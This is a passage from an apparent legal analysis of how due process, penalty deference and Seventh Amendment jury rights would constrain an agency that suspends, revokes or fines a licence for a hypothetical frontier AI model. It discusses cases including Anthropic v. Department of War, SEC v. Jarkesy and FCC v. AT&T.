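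The Supreme Court held that Barchi had a property interest in the licence, because New York could suspend it only for stated reasons. It allowed the state to suspend him before a full hearing. An expert's test gave officials good reason to believe that someone had drugged the horse, and Barchi had been able to give investigators his side. But state law set no deadline for the later hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days after it to decide. Barchi could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled on his objections, so the Court held the procedure unconstitutional.

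Trigger A fits *Barchi* well if the agency's test is as reliable as a laboratory analysis. Trigger B is less suited to immediate suspension, because attributing a loss to a model takes more judgment than reading a test result. Under Trigger B, the agency should therefore try harder to hear the developer's explanation before it acts.

The Supreme Court upheld a similar system in *Mackey v. Montrym*, also in 1979. Massachusetts suspended the licences of drivers who refused a breath test for 90 days, but drivers could have a hearing as soon as they handed their licences in. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court let federal inspectors shut down a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger. The statute gave inspectors fairly specific criteria, and a mine owner who asked for temporary relief could get an answer within five days.

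### National security and the right to reply

*Ralls*, the wind-farm case, shows the limits of an argument agencies often make, that national security leaves no time for a reply. Those limits apply even when the president makes the decision. The government claimed that Ralls had forfeited any protection by buying the projects without first asking for clearance. The appeals court in Washington held that Ralls owned them under state law, and that owners do not lose their right to fair procedure by taking a regulatory risk. The company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence but not the classified evidence.

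The same court went further on 18 August 2026 in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, brought by a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for vehicles. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies, which damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. The court held that these harms together amounted to the loss of a liberty interest under the "stigma-plus" doctrine. Unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for urgency, it had to notify Hesai first, disclose the unclassified evidence and consider a written reply. The court would not presume that a reply would have made no difference, but it left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. This account comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern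 District of California relied on *Hesai* nine days later to rule for Anthropic.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

Lin's case began as a contract dispute. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its services. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

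In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The formal designation is dated 3 March. Anthropic received a letter about it the following day, with 30 days to appeal, but saw the reasoning only after it had sued.

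Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, set out that reasoning in a four-page memorandum. He finished it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. His main concern was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Michael misunderstood the technology, a mistake that a single meeting with Anthropic's engineers could have corrected. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update the model, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government produced no contrary evidence, and later said its real worry was hidden flaws in future models. Lin replied that this danger was no reason to act without notice, because the Pentagon controls when it deploys a future model.

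On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for speech that the First Amendment protects. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms privately, but Lin found that it failed to prove this. The same restrictions had applied for two years without anyone raising a security concern, and the day after the designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

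On due process, Lin applied *Mathews* and the stigma-plus doctrine. Hegseth had officially treated Anthropic as a potential adversary, and the company had lost its right to compete for federal work, at an estimated cost to Anthropic, by its own account, of billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. The government argued that the company could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards, but Lin held that these options were not enough without a real emergency.

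Lin also found several violations of the APA. The government conceded that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The statute he used for the designation, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a military system, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Hegseth had also declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, a different official from Michael. Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext for a decision Hegseth had already announced.

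Lin also held that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, violated section 558(b), the ban on unauthorised sanctions and orders, when they cut off Anthropic's products. The agencies described this as internal housekeeping, but Lin treated the decisions as final orders because Anthropic had lost those agencies as customers, and held that the law did not authorise orders that violated the Constitution. Five other agencies won on this claim because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision. Anthropic lost its separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

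The ruling is only indirect authority on licences. Anthropic was excluded from government work but could still sell Claude to everyone else. Lin based the due process ruling on reputation and lost eligibility, and declined to decide whether the company also had a property interest. Section 558(c) did not come up, because Anthropic held no licence. A developer that lost its deployment licence would probably have a stronger interest, since it could no longer sell the model to anyone. But the agency would have a statute written for the purpose and, if it had prepared properly, better evidence than a four-page memorandum.

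In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for buying from another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do, but it does not explain why officials could not ask Anthropic how its technology worked before labelling the company a security risk.

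The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until a court in Washington decided a related case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the Washington ruling, reports no further action in the California case.

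### The Washington ruling

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that Act has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic sought review and lost by two votes to one on 25 September.

The 2018 Act is broader than the statute in Lin's case because it covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The government had by then dropped its mistaken claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. That mistake had badly damaged its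 case in California but did much less harm in Washington, where the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons and let it contest the decision, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Hegseth had also formally found an "urgent national security interest" in acting at once. Whether the notice was prompt is open to dispute, because Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the court that it received one document on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

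Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. In its petition, it criticises the majority for treating the lack of a hearing before the designation as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s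 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

An AI regulator would be unwise to rely on the Washington ruling while a rehearing is possible. Even if the ruling stands, it concerns what the military buys for its own use, where courts are unusually reluctant to interfere. A civilian agency that shut down a commercial product would probably have to explain more convincingly why it could not wait. The ruling also suggests that a developer that gets no chance to reply should immediately send the agency the evidence it would have offered, so that a court can see what difference it might have made.

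### Whether an agreed trigger can replace a hearing

A regulator might try to avoid hearings by having the developer agree in advance that the licence ends automatically if a stated event occurs. Such a clause limits what the parties can dispute. In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), a convicted sex offender wanted a hearing on whether he was still dangerous before the state put him on a public register. The Supreme Court ruled that he was not entitled to one, because the law based registration on the conviction alone. Likewise, Model M's developer could not demand a hearing under trigger B on whether it had been careful, because that trigger applies regardless of fault.

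But someone must still decide whether the event happened. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), Illinois had revoked a lorry driver's licence under a rule based on his repeated traffic offences. The Supreme Court did not require a hearing beforehand, largely because the driver could already have contested each offence in court. No court will have checked whether Model M completed 50 valid runs or contributed to a $100 million theft. If the agency's engineers decide that it did and the licence ends automatically, the developer loses the licence without a hearing on whether they were right.

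The agency can refuse a hearing if there is no real dispute. After Congress required proof that medicines work, the Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973) that the Food and Drug Administration could withdraw a drug's approval without a hearing if the maker's evidence plainly failed to meet published standards. The maker still won a hearing because it had submitted enough evidence to raise a genuine question. Under this approach, a developer would not get a hearing by merely calling the 50-run threshold too low. It would get one if it identified nine of Model M's 58 successful runs and showed that each had used a leaked password, because excluding them would reduce the count to 49, below the threshold.

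A company can also sign away its right to a hearing. In *D.H. Overmyer v. Frick* (1972), a warehouse company had agreed that its creditor could get a court judgment against it without notice, in return for easier payment terms. The Supreme Court upheld the agreement because the company had lawyers and had received something in exchange. The company could still ask an Ohio court to reopen the judgment if it had a valid defence. The precedent suits a negotiated agreement between a laboratory and the government better than a compulsory licence, because a developer that refuses a compulsory licence has to stop selling its model.

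Calling the loss of a licence an automatic lapse probably would not avoid section 558(c) either, because the licence ends only when an official finds that the trigger was met. A precise trigger is still useful because it could shorten a hearing from several weeks of evidence about whether Model M is dangerous to a day or two about a set of logs.

### A timetable for suspending Model M

Suppose the agency's test shows 58 successes in 100 runs, and intelligence officials warn that a criminal gang is already using Model M to prepare an attack. The statute could let the agency suspend the licence on the following timetable, with days counted from the suspension order.

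| Time | Step | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 hours before the order | The agency sends the developer its main evidence and hears a reply, unless even this delay is too dangerous | Engineers can spot a basic mistake in hours |
| Day 0 | A senior official signs an order with the facts, the trigger, the reason for urgency and the terms for lifting it | A court will judge the order on these reasons |
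| Day 1 | The agency hands over the full logs and other unclassified evidence | The developer needs them to answer, and the agency already has them |
| Day 3 | The developer may ask an independent official to lift the order | Two days to study the logs |
| Day 8 | The official decides whether the emergency justifies keeping the order | Five days, as for aviation emergencies |
| Day 20 | A hearing begins on whether the trigger was met | Time for a retest and expert reports |
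| Day 30 | The hearing officer gives a written decision | Ten days are enough for a narrow question |
| Day 45 | The suspension lapses if there is still no decision | The agency has a reason not to delay |

Officials will want to drop the 12-hour reply more than any other step. It might have prevented the central mistake in Michael's memorandum, and the delay does little harm unless the attack is hours away. If the agency skips the reply, the order should explain why. A developer that receives advance warning might hide evidence or let users download weights, so the agency should be able to order it to preserve its records and pause new releases when it gives notice.

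The steps on days 3 and 8 borrow from aviation law. A pilot or airline that loses a certificate under an emergency order has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency. The challenge goes to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration. The Board must rule on it within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days from the start. The early ruling on Model M would likewise concern only whether the danger was too urgent to wait. The official would need to find good evidence for the order but would not yet have to decide that the trigger was more likely met than not.

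Twenty days should be enough to prepare the main hearing. If each run takes about 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's typically did on Zero Energy, 100 runs in batches of 20 would take a little over three days. Experts for both sides would then have about two weeks to study the results. The developer could ask for longer, since the delay mostly hurts its own business, but the agency could not.

The Supreme Court accepted a slower procedure in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). Federal regulators had suspended an Iowa bank president after a grand jury indicted him, and the law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court relied partly on the indictment, because it meant an independent body had already found probable cause. Nobody outside the agency would have checked the case against Model M, so its developer should get a faster decision.

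The order should also go no further than the danger requires. If the gang needs Model M's ability to attack networks, disabling that ability may be enough. Hospitals and other essential users may need time to switch. In 1977 the US health secretary suspended the diabetes drug phenformin because it could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, but he allowed up to 90 days for patients to move to other treatments. A federal judge upheld the suspension and accepted that a hazard could be imminent even though the drug was not taken off the market immediately.

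If the agency also wants to revoke the licence, it should send the section 558(c) notice with the suspension order. The developer can then repair the model during the suspension, and the agency does not have to argue that the emergency excused it from giving the developer a chance to comply.

Congress should specify in the statute itself that the suspension lapses on day 45. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department had missed a 120-day deadline for deciding whether a county had misspent federal money. The Supreme Court held that the department could still recover the money, because Congress had not specified what would happen if the department missed the deadline. Without such a provision, a court could agree with Model M's developer about the delay and still leave the model switched off.

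## Choosing the penalty, and when courts defer to it

Even when the evidence supports the agency's finding and the hearing was fair, a developer can argue that the penalty was too harsh. Judges rarely accept this argument, because they largely leave the choice of penalty to the agency. They are much stricter about who may impose a fine. An agency may need a jury's verdict before it can collect one, even if it can revoke a very valuable licence by itself for the same breach.

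### The Glover rule

The leading case concerns a stockyard in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, that sold farmers' cattle on commission, for which it needed a federal registration. Investigators found it recording falsely low weights in 1964, 1966 and 1967, and officials warned it informally. After they found the same thing in 1969, the Agriculture Department ordered it to stop and suspended its registration for 20 days. A federal appeals court agreed that the stockyard had broken the law but called the suspension "unconscionable". It believed that the department normally suspended firms only for intentional and flagrant violations, and that the order to stop and the bad publicity were enough.

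The U.S. Supreme Court restored the suspension in *Butz v. Glover Livestock Comm'n Co* (1973). It held that a court may overturn an agency's penalty only if the penalty is "unwarranted in law" or "without justification in fact". The statute allowed suspension for any violation and did not require equal penalties for similar ones, so "mere unevenness" between cases was not unlawful. The stockyard's disregard of earlier warnings was enough to justify the suspension. Two justices dissented because they thought the lower court had properly applied the principle that like cases should be treated alike.

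*Glover* would help the agency if Model M's developer complained that a rival with a similar model had kept its licence. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a maker of car parts asked the courts to delay an order against its pricing until the Federal Trade Commission had acted against competitors doing the same. The Supreme Court left the timing to the Commission. In *Samuel Zimmerman v. United States of America* (1998), the Third Circuit applied *Glover* to a licensed dog dealer and repeated that a penalty is not invalid merely because other offenders were treated more leniently.

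Courts have accepted the loss of a whole business on the same reasoning. For about 12 years, a radio station in Albany, New York, hid from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that a network executive and his family owned 24 per cent of its shares. The FCC refused to renew the station's licence, although it had treated some other stations more mildly. In *FCC v. WOKO* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, saying that the "fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed". An AI developer that hid even a minor incident from its regulator could expect little sympathy from a court.

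### Where deference runs out

Courts do not defer to an agency's choice of penalty if its statute does not allow that penalty. The statute in *Glover* let the department suspend a stockyard "for a reasonable specified period", so the department could not have used that provision to revoke the registration permanently.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made a less obvious mistake of this kind with Steadman, the fund manager whose case later settled the standard of proof at agency hearings. He had concealed loans from banks that held his funds' money, and his companies had filed reports late after he cut their staff. The SEC excluded him from the industry indefinitely and ordered him to sell his company. In choosing that penalty, it counted breaches of a duty that Congress had told it to enforce through the courts. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 1979 that the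 SEC could not do this. For the same reason, the agency that licenses Model M should not count a suspected copyright infringement as a further ground for revocation, because only a court may decide whether the infringement occurred.

The Fifth Circuit also found the SEC's reasons inadequate for such a severe penalty, though it did not call the exclusion excessive. It held that an agency must justify a severe penalty more fully than a mild one and, if it chooses its most drastic penalty, must explain why a milder one would not work. The SEC had to consider how serious the conduct was, whether it was repeated and intentional, whether Steadman admitted the wrong and gave believable assurances that he would not repeat it, and whether his job would let him do it again. The court warned that excluding someone over isolated careless breaches would be a gross abuse of discretion.

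Not all appeals courts have followed the Fifth Circuit's rule. In *Rizek v. SEC* (2000), a stockbroker permanently barred from the industry asked the First Circuit to require the SEC to show that a less drastic remedy would not protect the public. The court refused and upheld the bar. Even in the Fifth Circuit, the duty to explain does not guarantee a lighter penalty. In *Thornton v. SEC* (1999), the court applied its rule and upheld a three-year exclusion. An AI regulator may not know where the developer will sue, so its order should always explain why a milder measure was not enough. The explanation takes a page or two, and without it the agency could lose the case.

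However, a severe penalty does not raise the standard of proof. The appeals court in Washington had required "clear and convincing" evidence in securities fraud cases, partly because people could lose their livelihoods, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in Steadman's case.

Agencies also lose when they depart from their own past cases without explanation. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the health department had barred three former executives of the maker of the painkiller OxyContin from federal health programmes for 12 years, after they pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the drug's misleading marketing. The appeals court in Washington agreed that the department could exclude them but rejected the length of the ban, because the department had not explained why it was so much longer than in comparable cases. *Glover* lets an agency impose different penalties in similar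 cases, but the agency still has to give a reason when someone points out the difference.

In *Morall v. DEA* (2005), the same court set aside the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA's) revocation of a doctor's registration to handle controlled drugs. The agency had ignored important evidence in the doctor's favour, and the penalty was out of line with its earlier decisions. In *Jones Total Health Care Pharmacy v. DEA* (2018), the appeals court in Atlanta upheld the revocation of a Florida pharmacy's registration. The pharmacy had filled suspicious opioid prescriptions and would not accept responsibility, and the court held that the agency could reasonably doubt that it would behave better in future. If a developer denies that Model M met a trigger, the licensing agency may likewise treat the denial as a sign that the developer cannot be trusted, so the developer's lawyers should offer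 repairs while they contest the facts.

When a court rejects a penalty, it normally sends the case back to the agency. In *Herbert Beck v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1969), the Sixth Circuit described the SEC's discretion as "not limitless" and required it to give reasons. A year later the same court cancelled the penalty. In *Arthur Lipper Corporation III v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1976), the appeals court in New York itself cut a permanent exclusion to a year's suspension, and one of its judges protested that the court was putting its own judgment in place of the agency's. Such rulings are rare, and a developer that wins on this ground is more likely to get a second decision than a lighter penalty. For example, the industry's regulator barred a broker named Saad for false expense claims, and in 2013 a court sent his case back because the SEC had ignored mitigating facts.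 The SEC considered them, kept the bar, and won in court in 2020.

### Whether Loper Bright has weakened the rule

Developers will argue that *Glover* is outdated because *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies. But *Loper Bright* probably does not affect *Glover*, because it ended deference only on what a statute means. The Court noted there that the APA requires judges to defer to agencies on policymaking and findings of fact, and *Glover* treats the choice of penalty as a matter of policy. *Seven County*, the railway case, supports the same reading.

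*Loper Bright* does affect the first half of the *Glover* test, whether the penalty is "unwarranted in law". Suppose Model M's statute lets the agency suspend a licence for "serious or repeated" breaches, and the agency suspends it over two late reports in five years. The judge now decides whether two breaches count as "repeated". If the judge decides they do, the agency still chooses between a 10-day and a 60-day suspension, and a court will interfere only if that choice is unreasonable.

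*Glover* itself fits this approach. The justices interpreted the statute themselves and concluded from its broad wording that Congress wanted the department to be able to suspend careless firms as well as dishonest ones. They deferred to the department only on whether to use that power.

### Why a fine may need a jury

Until the 1970s, domestic regulators mostly relied on withdrawing licences and ordering companies to stop. Fines later became their most common penalty, and for decades many agencies imposed them after a hearing before one of their own judges.

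The Supreme Court cut back that practice in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). After an in-house hearing, the SEC had found that George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, had misled investors. It fined him and his firm $300,000 and barred him from the industry. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", meaning the kind of claim that English courts of law heard. Claims for orders such as injunctions went to the courts of equity, which sat without juries. Six of the nine justices held that the jury right covered the SEC's claim, because a fine meant to punish is a remedy from the courts of law and the claim closely resembled ordinary fraud. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What SEC v. Jarkesy Means for the Future of Agency Adjudication* notes that the Court relied on this ground alone and did not decide other constitutional objections to the SEC's procedure.

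Agencies responded quickly. The SEC began taking cases to court that it had once heard itself, and the federal energy regulator ended its in-house proceedings in September 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *From ALJs to Article III* (2025).

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a different system of fines in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). AT&T and Verizon had sold access to their customers' locations, and a Missouri sheriff had gained access through one service by uploading irrelevant papers instead of a warrant. The FCC decided that the companies had failed to protect the data and issued orders for about $57 million and $47 million. Both paid, then argued in the appeals courts that they should have had a jury trial first. Eight justices ruled against them on 4 June 2026.

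The companies lost because, as the Supreme Court read the statute, they were never obliged to pay. The FCC could not seize their property or place a lien on it. An unpaid order accrued no interest or further penalty, and the FCC could not hold it against a company in other proceedings. To get the money, the Justice Department would have had to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury as though the FCC had never found anything. At that trial, the company could challenge both the FCC's facts and its reading of the law. In *Jarkesy*, by contrast, the SEC could enforce its fine immediately, for example by taking part of the person's wages, without a jury ever considering whether the person had committed fraud.

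Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with this reading but dissented because the orders had told the companies to pay within 30 days. He also noted that when AT&T and Verizon paid, no company had ever had a jury trial under that procedure. The majority left open whether the two companies could get their money back on the ground that the orders had misled them. An AI regulator should therefore state on the first page of any such order that the developer does not have to pay until a court orders it to.

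The FCC kept a good deal of practical power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) points out that a company may still face a long investigation, a public finding of liability and years of uncertainty about whether the government will sue. Many companies will settle. But the Justice Department may decline a case that the regulator wants to bring. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests that Congress could let the regulator's own lawyers go to court.

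### When an agency can still collect without one

Agencies can impose some binding fines without a jury. The Supreme Court has long allowed them to decide disputes over "public rights", which include tax collection, immigration, public benefits and patents. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court extended this exception to the jury requirement to fines for breaking detailed workplace safety rules. In *Jarkesy*, it distinguished *Atlas Roofing* without overruling it, because the safety rules resembled a building code and had no equivalent in the common law.

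Appeals courts have since disagreed about how far the exception goes. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) surveys their decisions, several of which involve licensed or closely supervised businesses:

| Case and court | What the agency penalised | Could the agency decide? |
|---|---|---|
| *Axalta* (Third Circuit) | Breaking air transport rules for hazardous goods | Yes, because the rules were technical |
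| *Sligo Creek* (Fourth Circuit) | Breaking health and safety rules for nursing homes | Yes, because the duties were new and did not depend on injury |
| *Ortega* (Fifth Circuit) | Unsafe banking practices | Yes, because the government had long controlled banks |
| *Sun Valley* (Third Circuit) | Failing to give foreign farm workers promised housing | No, because the claim was like a contract dispute |
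| *Texas Tobacco Barn* (Fifth Circuit) | Selling vapes without federal authorisation | No, because it resembled old claims over bad food and false quality |

A fine for breaching trigger C, the 72-hour reporting rule, would have a good chance of being upheld in the Third and Fourth Circuits, because the duty is precise and new, and a developer can breach it without injuring anyone. A fine under trigger B, or one for lying in the licence application, would be harder to defend. The first would involve a claim of causing damage and the second a claim of deceit, and juries have decided both kinds of claim for centuries.

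*Texas Tobacco Barn* is the most worrying of these decisions for a licensing agency, because the seller's offence was marketing a product the government had not approved. A company that deployed a frontier model without a licence would make the same argument. The Fifth Circuit also looks for a long history of government control, which it found for banks, but government control of AI is recent. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Sun Valley*, so these tests may not last. Congress can copy the FCC's system instead, so a new statute should not depend on any of them.

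### A $20 million fine for ten days

Suppose the statute governing Model M copies the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The agency orders a shutdown and concludes that the developer kept the model running for ten days, so the maximum fine is $200 million. The developer replies that it cut off its customers at the end of the sixth day, and that the traffic after that came from its own engineers checking the shutdown.

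If the agency can collect the fine itself, it hears the dispute, finds ten days of defiance and demands $200 million. It can place a lien on the developer's property, and interest at 5 per cent a year adds about $27,000 a day. The developer can appeal, but the court will uphold the finding of ten days if a reasonable person could have reached it. This procedure is very close to what *Jarkesy* forbids. Unless the public rights exception applies, the court will cancel the whole fine, however strong the evidence.

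Under the FCC's system, the agency makes the same finding and issues an order for the same amount, and the developer does nothing. To collect, the government has to sue and prove each day of defiance to a jury. If jurors believe the engineers, the maximum falls to $120 million. The judge may then set the actual figure, because under *Tull v. United States* (1987) the jury decides liability and the judge can decide the amount.

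Congress could give the agency's findings some weight at that trial. In *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad* (1915), the Supreme Court allowed a regulator's report to serve as initial evidence that the other side could rebut, so long as the jury made the final decision. The *AT&T* opinion cites *Meeker* with approval, although the FCC's findings get no such weight. Under a statute like that, Model M's developer would have to rebut the agency's logs instead of merely casting doubt on them.

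A fine that takes years to collect is a poor way to enforce an emergency order. If Model M brings in $30 million a day, a developer that defies the order for ten days takes in $300 million, which is more than the maximum fine. If the developer expects a 60 per cent chance of losing before the jury, it would value the fine at only $120 million, and at less after accounting for the delay. In an emergency the agency needs a way to stop the model, and it can pursue the fine later.

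Large daily fines could also violate the Eighth Amendment, which bars excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in undeclared cash. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. The Court has not settled whether this protection extends to companies. If it does, a court would probably uphold a $200 million fine for keeping a dangerous model running, but not the same fine for reporting a trivial incident ten days late.

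### Revoking a licence over an unpaid fine

A drafter who copies the FCC's system could also let the agency revoke the licence if the developer does not pay a fine within 60 days, but this may remove the feature that saved the FCC's orders. Most licensing bodies would think such a clause reasonable, since a company that ignores a fine looks like one that ignores the rules.

The agency still could not seize money, and a jury would still hear the case from the beginning if the government sued. But a developer that did nothing could, on day 61, lose a product that earns $30 million a day, so it would pay the $200 million without being sued, and no jury would hear the case. The Supreme Court reasoned in *AT&T* that the companies had no duty to pay partly because the statute stopped the FCC from penalising them for ignoring an order. Model M's clause would let the agency penalise the developer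 for doing so.

The government could reply that revocation is a separate penalty that needs no jury, so threatening it does not take away the right to one. It could also argue that the Constitution permits hard choices. The *AT&T* opinion compares the companies' position to that of a criminal defendant who pleads guilty because a trial might bring a longer sentence, which courts allow. But the companies feared damage to their reputations, which the Court thought uncertain. The Court also repeated that the government may not make a constitutional right too burdensome to use. Losing the licence for refusing to pay is a certain and severe consequence that the agency itself imposes, and I expect most judges would see it as a way of collecting the fine.

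The safer clause lets the agency revoke only if the developer has not paid after a court has ordered it to and any appeal has ended. Late-payment charges, or a refusal to consider the developer's next model until it pays, would cause the same problem as the 60-day clause. The agency can still act on the breach itself without waiting for the fine. The Supreme Court accepted that the FCC may consider the facts behind an unpaid order in a later case, because the company can dispute those facts again. An agency that believes the developer defied a shutdown order can therefore begin revocation proceedings based on the defiance, without citing the unpaid fine.

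### Whether revocation itself needs a jury

Jarkesy was fined and barred from working in the industry, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the fine. That leaves room to argue about whether the ruling covers penalties that revoke a licence without imposing a fine.

The case against requiring a jury is fairly strong. In *AT&T*, the Supreme Court rejected the claim that damage to a company's reputation requires a jury even when no money is at stake, because the Seventh Amendment covers only suits worth more than twenty dollars. A revocation order brings the government no money, and it looks more like an injunction than a fine. Patent law offers a close parallel. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Court let the Patent Office cancel a patent it had already granted, with no court or jury, because a patent is a "public franchise" that the government creates and may reconsider.

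A developer would answer that a patent gives its owner a monopoly that would not exist without the government, whereas a deployment licence only lifts a ban on selling the developer's own product. It would add that a licence worth billions exceeds the twenty-dollar threshold.

It could also cite the Fifth Circuit's March 2026 ruling in *Intuit v. FTC*. The Federal Trade Commission had found Intuit's advertisements for "free" software deceptive and restricted such advertising for 20 years, but did not fine the company. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fifth Circuit still held that only a court could issue the order, because the claim closely resembled fraud and therefore concerned private rights. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. If the same reasoning covers licences, an agency in that circuit would have to sue to revoke one whenever its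 reasons resembled an old common law claim. The ruling does not give anyone a right to a jury, however, because courts of equity had none.

The *Axalta* and *Sligo Creek* decisions support the opposite view. If an agency may impose a binding fine for breaking technical rules without going to court, it should also be able to withdraw a licence for breaking the same rules. In *Smith v. SEC*, which the Sixth Circuit heard in October 2025, a broker challenged his exclusion from the industry and an order to repay about $130,000. The government replied that both measures were equitable and so fell outside *Jarkesy*. The judges asked whether Smith had raised the issue in time, so Arnold & Porter thought the court might not decide it.

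For Model M, the strength of an argument like Intuit's may depend largely on the trigger. Revocation under trigger A should be the safest, because a failed cyber exercise has no counterpart in the common law. Trigger B is the most exposed, since it requires proof that the model contributed to a loss. Congress can authorise the agency to seek revocation from a federal judge if a court ever rules that it must. Congress could also let the developer choose between the agency and the court at the start. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Fifth Circuit viewed agency hearings more favourably when both sides had agreed to them.

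The agency should also seek the fine and the revocation in separate proceedings. In its 2022 Jarkesy decision, the Fifth Circuit held that when a case mixes the two kinds of remedy, a jury should find the facts they share. An agency that sought a $200 million fine and revocation in one hearing might have to wait for a jury verdict before it could impose either.

If a trial does come first, the agency can build on it. After a federal court case in which Conrad Seghers, an investment adviser, was the defendant,

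 the SEC barred him permanently from working for one, without holding a full hearing of its own. In *Seghers v. SEC*, the D.C. Circuit (2008) upheld the bar. An AI regulator that had won a jury's verdict on trigger B could likewise save itself a second argument about what happened and go straight to whether the licence should survive it.

### Fixed tables and case-by-case choice

Congress or the agency could fix the penalty for each breach in advance. A fixed penalty gives developers clear notice and leaves little room for favouritism or arguments about consistency, but it can be harsh. Under the food assistance laws, a shop that trades benefits for cash even once is normally banned permanently from accepting them, though the Agriculture Department may fine it instead if it had an effective compliance programme. In *Traficanti v. United States* (2000), the federal appeals court in Richmond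 upheld a permanent ban on a shopkeeper whose employee had broken the rules without his knowledge. A rule that revoked Model M's licence for any late report would likewise be easy to apply but hard to justify.

Choosing the penalty case by case avoids such results, but the agency must then give full reasons for every decision and will have few past cases to compare. The first developer to lose a licence can say that nobody could have predicted it, and later ones can look for earlier cases that ended in a milder penalty.

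Most established regulators use something in between. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts violations into four levels of severity and starts from a standard fine, which it adjusts according to the operator's record, whether the operator found the problem itself and how well the operator fixed it. In *Cross v. United States*, the Agriculture Department had relied on similar written guidance, which took account of earlier warnings, to bar a shop from the food stamp programme for a year after a clerk broke the rules. The appeals court held that a judge may review the length of a ban as well as the violation, but only to see whether the choice of length was arbitrary. An agency can largely meet that test by showing that it followed its published guidance.

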